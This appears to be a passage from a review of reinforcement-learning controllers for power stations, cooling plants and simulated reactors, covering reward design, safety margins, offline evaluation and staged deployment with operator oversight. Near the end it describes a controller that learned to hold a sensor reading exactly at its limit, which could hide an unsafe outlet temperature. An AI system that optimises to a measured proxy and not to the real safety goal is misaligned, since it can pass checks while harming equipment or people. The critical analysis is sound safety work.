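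DeepThermal learned from one to two years of logs from each station, or one to two million records taken 20 to 30 seconds apart. The team left out very old data because the equipment had since changed or deteriorated. The reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2. Unlike the data-centre policy, DeepThermal has a cost separate from the reward. This cost is a weighted sum of violations of load, pressure and temperature limits, with weights that experts chose, and training limits its expected value.

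Zhan and colleagues considered the records too few to find the best strategy, so they trained a simulator on them. Its structure follows the coal through grinding, burning and steam production. They did not fully trust it, and applied two checks to each simulated step. First, they add small random changes to the input and discard the step if the prediction varies too much. Second, they estimate a score $p$ for how common the state and action are in the log. If $p$ is below a threshold $l$, they reduce the reward:

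$$\hat r\leftarrow\frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,(l-p)} .$$

With $\kappa=5$, the value used in the paper's benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The formula doesn't change the predicted cost, so an unfamiliar step earns less reward but isn't treated as more dangerous. A cautious method would also raise the predicted cost.

The control room's screen shows each current setting with the recommended one below it, and marks large differences in red. Operators make the changes themselves. In six tests of one to about two hours at two of the stations, efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. Such gains are valuable in an industry where modern units already reach 90 to 94 per cent. Zhan and colleagues calculate that half a point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

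The evidence that the gain would last a year is weak. The published figures are the highest values reached, and there was no comparison period in which operators tried to improve efficiency without the policy's advice. Zhan and colleagues report safe operation at all four stations, but the policy acted on the boiler only through an operator, so the safety record reflects the operator and the policy together.

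### Alternating with the existing controller

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane Technologies, made a stronger comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a new controller at a university's chilled-water plant and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the new controller and the existing one ran on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The new controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The team had tuned the existing controller beforehand, so the gain over an average plant's controller might be larger.

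This controller retrained every day on the latest data instead of learning from a fixed log, and it chose an exploratory action 5 per cent of the time. The existing controller had left almost a year of records, but it followed fixed rules and many of its settings never changed. A network trained on these records could predict energy use well from the weather and the load without using the actions, which made it useless for choosing between them. The team eventually trained only on records from the new controller, although the old log held about ten times as much data.

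This matters for owners of automated plants, because a long and tidy log may contain almost nothing about the effects of different actions. The data-centre policy did learn from an existing controller's log, perhaps partly because PID controllers adjust fans and valves as temperatures change, while the fixed rules left many settings untouched. The invented cooling plant's log contains more varied actions than either, at least by day, because its operators have different habits.

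Every five minutes, the Trane controller considers up to 100,000 combinations of settings. For each one, ten networks predict the energy use and 24 measurements that must stay within limits over the next 15 minutes. The controller rejects a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeds a limit. For example, if the water must stay below 45 °F and the networks predict a peak of 44.6 °F with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F, the controller rejects the combination because the total is 45.1 °F. It then adds a similar margin for uncertainty to the predicted energy use of each remaining combination, and usually picks the one with the lowest total.

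In this trial, the controller met the limits on measurements "most of the time", about as often as the existing controller. Some of the limits turned out to be too strict for both. This rate of violations may be acceptable for comfort and efficiency in a building, but a chemical reactor would need far fewer. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran close to capacity and left the controller fewer options.

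### Why most tests stay in simulation

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, find that work on real equipment is relatively rare and mostly concerns low-risk tasks such as managing energy in buildings. Research on the power grid relies mainly on simulation because a mistake could be dangerous. Most of the grid's limits must hold at every instant, but many learning methods limit only an average or encourage compliance without ensuring it. Su and colleagues add that a method with a theoretical guarantee may still fail in operation because the simulator differs from the grid, and demand and renewable generation are uncertain.

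Bloor and colleagues point to two properties that conventional control engineers expect in process plants and that standard reinforcement learning does not provide. One is stability, meaning that disturbances die out instead of growing. The other is offset-free tracking, meaning that a measurement settles exactly at its target despite a constant disturbance. For example, if dust weakens the fans in the cooling plant, a PID controller keeps raising their speed as long as the hall is above its target, because the accumulated error keeps growing. A learned policy that reacts only to the current state might let the hall settle half a degree too warm.

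Bloor and colleagues therefore favour combining learned policies with established control methods. In one design, a learned policy chooses the targets and a conventional controller tracks them within the limits. The Trane system similarly sent targets to the existing equipment controllers, whereas the data-centre policy set fan speeds and valve positions directly.

Start-ups and changes of product are harder still, because the plant passes through conditions it rarely visits. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, want to automate these operations before the experts who know how to run them retire. They tested their method only in simulation, on the start-up of a polymer reactor and a change of grade on a paper machine. At each step, HOFLON searches for the action that maximises

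$$\hat Q(s,a)-\lambda_1\,\phi(s,a)-\lambda_2\,\|a-a_{\text{prev}}\|^2 .$$

The first term is the predicted long-term reward. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error $\phi$ is large for combinations unlike those in the log. The third term discourages sudden changes from the previous action.

On the reactor, HOFLON earned an average reward of 13,044, compared with 10,583 for implicit Q-learning and 10,135 for the controllers that produced the log. The reward measures distance from the targets, progress towards them and the size of control movements, with no separate limit for a runaway reaction. The autoencoder term, which Durkin and colleagues treat as the safety constraint, measures how familiar an action is. Their log includes badly tuned runs that came close to being unsafe, so actions from those runs also count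 as familiar. The log came from 100 runs of simulated feedback controllers, so the tests cannot show whether HOFLON would capture the skill of a retiring operator.

### Sensor readings and human judgments

All four projects could compute a reward for every record. People contributed in other ways.

| Project | Computed from sensors and settings | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Fan and valve use, temperatures near or above their limits | The limits, and a map of which units affect which sensors |
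| Coal combustion | Efficiency, emissions, violations of load, pressure and temperature limits | Weights for the goals and violations |
| Chilled-water plants | Energy use and 24 limited measurements | The limits, 59 rules for actions, and a rule for how many chillers to run |
| Reactor and paper machine (simulated) | Distance from the targets and size of control movements | The targets and weights |

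The data-centre trial is good evidence that a policy can learn from an ordinary log how actions affect temperature and energy, and use that knowledge to improve on the existing controller. It provides no evidence that 200 yes-or-no answers or 1,000 comparisons are enough to teach a policy what an operator considers safe, because none of the four projects learned from such judgments. The deep brain stimulation study had a few labels from a real patient, and PreSa used human judges for driving, but both tested their policies in simulation.

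The Trane trials show why human judgments would be useful. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily tell whether a situation broke a constraint, but could not list all the constraints in advance. Managers had never needed to write them down so precisely. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities through several nested conditions. The rules sometimes contradicted one another, which left the controller with no permitted action, and sometimes ruled out something the existing controller did routinely. The team resolved these problems through repeated discussions with the managers and Trane, and suggested using human feedback more directly in future work.

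Preferences and safety labels are meant to solve that problem. The field experience suggests they are needed, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on a few such judgments would be reliable enough to control a plant.

Sensor-based limits also have a weakness, because a policy learns to keep the sensor reading within the limit whether or not the reading is accurate. At one of the Trane sites, the sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, which was used to check that the water met its limit of 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47 °F so that the main sensor read exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as a success, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the same settings would have sent out water at 47 °F with no violation recorded.

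### Introducing a controller in stages

Before a new policy touches the cooling plant, the engineers can try to estimate its performance from the log. This is called offline evaluation. One standard method gives each recorded episode a weight according to how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat J_c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,C_i,$$

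where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $C_i$ the recorded cost of episode $i$. Suppose the operators run the fans fast 80 per cent of the time and slowly 20 per cent, while the new policy would do so 70 and 30 per cent of the time. Each fast minute then multiplies the weight by 0.875 and each slow minute by 1.5. Over 240 minutes, the weights become so unequal that the year's 2,190 episodes are worth less than a single unweighted one. Half-hour clips fare much better, and the year's 17,520 clips are worth about 2,800. The log can therefore test the short-term effects of a modest change, but only from states that the operators reached. With a controller that always takes the same action in the same state, the method cannot evaluate any other action.

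The alternative is to rely on a learned model, which needs its own checks. Luo and colleagues changed one setting at a time, for example a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what their engineers expected. They built a large set of these tests and used the average error to decide whether to deploy a new model. They accepted some changes to the model's inputs that improved these results but made ordinary predictions less accurate. The data-centre researchers also inspected the policy's proposed actions before letting it control anything.

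The next stage is a shadow trial, in which the policy receives live data and proposes actions that nobody carries out. Durkin and colleagues recommend recording how far its proposals differ from the actual actions, how well it predicts rewards, and how close the plant comes to its limits. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a difference should count as a warning. A shadow trial can reveal faulty sensors and absurd proposals, but the existing controller still determines which states occur. If the policy's actions would gradually warm the hall, the trial won't show what the policy would propose once the hall was warmer.

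In advisory mode, as in DeepThermal, the policy recommends actions and an operator can refuse them. Each refusal also provides new information, a human judgment about a particular action in a particular state. The engineers at the cooling plant could ask the operator to record her reasons, which might also reveal facts missing from the log. But a person cannot check dozens of settings every half minute for months, and an operator who has accepted a hundred good recommendations may check the next one less carefully.

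After that, the engineers can give the policy limited authority. The data centre's operator at first allowed the researchers to control only four units in each room, while PID controllers ran the others. Once the results were good, they moved to six units and then to all of them. The remaining PID controllers can compensate for some of the policy's mistakes, which makes the early stages safer but less informative about how the policy would behave alone. Fixed ranges for each setting, or a safety filter, can limit the policy's authority further.

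The old controller has to remain available throughout. At the Trane sites, a person had to switch the new controller on, and either side could switch it off at any time. Control returned automatically to the old controller if a violation exceeded the tolerance or if the new controller found no acceptable action. The building's management system also checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment.

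In a more dangerous plant, switching back to the old controller only after a violation would be too late. In the invented cooling plant, no controller can keep the hall within its limit if the chiller trips while the hall is above 29 °C. The old controller would have to take over well before the limit, and the engineers would have to test that it can recover from the states the new policy leaves the plant in.

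Even a careful trial shows savings much sooner than it shows safety. Suppose 2 per cent of the operators' episodes are unsafe and the engineers want to know whether a new policy has doubled that rate. They would need about 900 episodes under each controller to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. At six episodes a day, the 1,800 episodes would take 300 days. Sensors could count violations of a temperature limit automatically, but if safety depends on the operator's judgment, she would have to review every episode. That would take her 150 hours, nearly nine times as long as she had for labelling the training data.
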